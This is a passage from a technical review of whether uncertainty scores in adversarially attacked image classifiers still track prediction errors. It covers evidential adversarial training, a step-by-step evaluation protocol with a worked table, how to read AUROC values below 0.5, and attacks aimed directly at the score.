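Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives a = z − β(2z − 1). For z = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the trained network is underconfident. It predicts 0.82 for a class that is right 90% of the time, and its entropy is 0.47 instead of 0.33.

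Ledda and colleagues argue that adversarial training limits how far an attacker can move the entropy. An attacker who wants low entropy must reduce it by more, and one who wants maximum entropy must reach the decision boundary, which the training makes harder. They attacked the entropy of 23 adversarially trained networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and concluded that the training protects uncertainty estimates without a separate defence.

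But entropy can be stable without following error. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* compares many kinds of adversarial training and finds that several made the network more accurate under attack but made its uncertainty worse at separating right from wrong answers.

The remedy in that paper, evidential adversarial training, has the network output evidence e_c ≥ 0 for each class. Adding 1 gives α_c = e_c + 1, and the probability of class c is α_c divided by the sum of all the α values. During training, the attacker looks for noise that changes log α as much as possible, rather than noise that causes a wrong answer. The network learns to classify clean images while keeping log α similar for the clean and attacked versions. Users reject inputs whose class probabilities have high entropy.

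On CIFAR-10 with a Wide-ResNet, the method achieved a better trade-off between accuracy and error ranking than earlier kinds of adversarial training, averaged over clean images and images attacked with AutoAttack. However, the accepted answers of a hardened network can still be wrong far more often under PGD.

The CLIP study used a similar remedy, retraining the model's image encoder on attacked pictures and penalising changes in the evidence. Attacked pictures then scored more consistently as more uncertain than clean ones, and average accuracy under PGD rose to 32%. Average accuracy on clean pictures fell from 64% to 54%, a large loss for anyone who expects few attacks. These studies examined entropy and evidence, so it is still not known whether adversarial training stops feature density from reversing. The clusters that Su and colleagues saw after such training make this plausible for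 images the network has learned to classify.

### A test for any score

Testing whether a score follows error requires labelled test images, an attack and a series of attack strengths, such as 0, 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 12 and 16 divided by 255.

1. Attack every image at every strength, starting from the clean version each time, and record the loss, the score and whether the prediction is right.
2. Plot the mean loss and the mean score against ε on the same chart. Add the median score.
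3. Compute the rank correlation between mean loss and mean score across the values of ε.
4. At each ε, compute the share of images whose loss is above its clean value and whose score is below its clean value.
5. At each ε separately, compute the AUROC for errors, with wrong predictions as the positive cases.
6. Repeat everything with random noise of equal size. Flipping the sign of each pixel's change at random keeps the size the same, apart from pixels at the limits of the brightness scale.

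Some details can spoil the comparison. The attack should target whatever makes the predictions, so if an ensemble's predictions are averaged, it should target the whole ensemble. With PGD, the number of steps times the step size must be at least ε, or larger values of ε will not produce stronger attacks. The stopping rule should also be the same throughout.

The one-feature example shows why several measurements are needed. Suppose four images from the class centred on 3 have clean features of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the attack subtracts the same amount from each. The images are scored with DDU, and ties count as half in the AUROC.

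| Shift | Mean loss | Mean score | Share with higher loss and lower score | AUROC for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 2.36 | – | no errors |
| 1.5 | 0.77 | 3.46 | 25% | 0.83 |
| 2.5 | 3.02 | 3.71 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 3.5 | 6.77 | 3.46 | 25% | 0.17 |
| 4.5 | 12.0 | 2.72 | 50% | only errors |
| 5.5 | 18.0 | 2.24 | 50% | only errors |

The mean score clearly rises and then falls, but this is not visible in its rank correlation with mean loss, which is −0.32. The mean score is the same at shifts of 1.5 and 3.5, yet the AUROC drops from 0.83 to 0.17. At 1.5, the one misclassified image is near the boundary, where density is low. At 3.5, the one image still classified correctly is near the boundary, while two of the three mistakes are well inside the wrong cluster. The attacked images at 3.5 still score higher on average than the clean ones, so an experimenter who compared only mean scores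 would approve of the result, even though the score ranks the errors almost backwards.

Comparing the score under random and adversarial noise helps to explain why it falls. If it drops by a similar amount under both, it is probably reacting to disturbance in general, such as feature vectors becoming shorter. If it drops only under adversarial noise, the fall is related to the directions that raise the loss.

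### Reading an AUROC below 0.5

If the AUROC for errors is below 0.5, a user who accepts low-scoring answers can expect to do worse than one who accepts answers at random. But the value needs enough cases behind it. For a score with no information, the AUROC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

√((m + n + 1)/(12mn))

where m is the number of wrong predictions and n the number of right ones. With 100 wrong and 900 right, this is 0.03, so an AUROC of 0.40 is clear evidence of a reversal. With 10 wrong and 990 right it is 0.09, and 0.40 could easily be chance. The same problem returns at high attack strengths, when few right predictions are left.

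What an AUROC measures also depends on which cases count as positive. In the PGD experiment by Schweighofer and colleagues, a low AUROC means that successful attacks look more certain than clean images. The fifth step instead measures how well entropy separates right from wrong answers among attacked images, which this AUROC does not show.

Flipping a score that moves the wrong way is no more reliable for entropy than for OC. When Schweighofer and colleagues treated low entropy as the warning sign, it was the best detector of PGD images, but the same rule would fail on their FGSM images. They point out that an attacker could also add a constraint that keeps entropy close to its value on the clean image.

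### Attacks the test did not try

FGSM and PGD raise the loss without regard to the score, so passing the test under both does not rule out an attack designed to lower the score. Such an attack is often easy to build. Let r be the cosine of the angle between the gradients of the loss and the score. For a small step of fixed Euclidean length, an attacker can leave the score unchanged and raise the loss at √(1 − r²) times the maximum rate, which is 87% of the maximum for r = 0.5 and 44% for r = 0.9. Tilting the step slightly further away from the score's gradient lowers the score while still raising the loss.

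Ledda, Angioni and colleagues attacked DUQ's uncertainty directly, and DDU and OC can be attacked the same way because their formulas are simple functions of the features. A thorough test therefore includes an attack that maximises L − λs, where s is the score, for several values of λ. Scores such as QUAM are harder to attack this way because each evaluation involves a search, but this doesn't show that they are safe.

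A score can also pass the test because the attack is weak. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* notes that poor attack settings, or a network whose gradients give the attacker little guidance, can make a model look more robust than it is. If the attack is working, PGD should raise the loss at least as much as FGSM at the same ε, and the error rate should approach 100% when ε is very large. If either check fails, the attack needs fixing before the score's result can be trusted.
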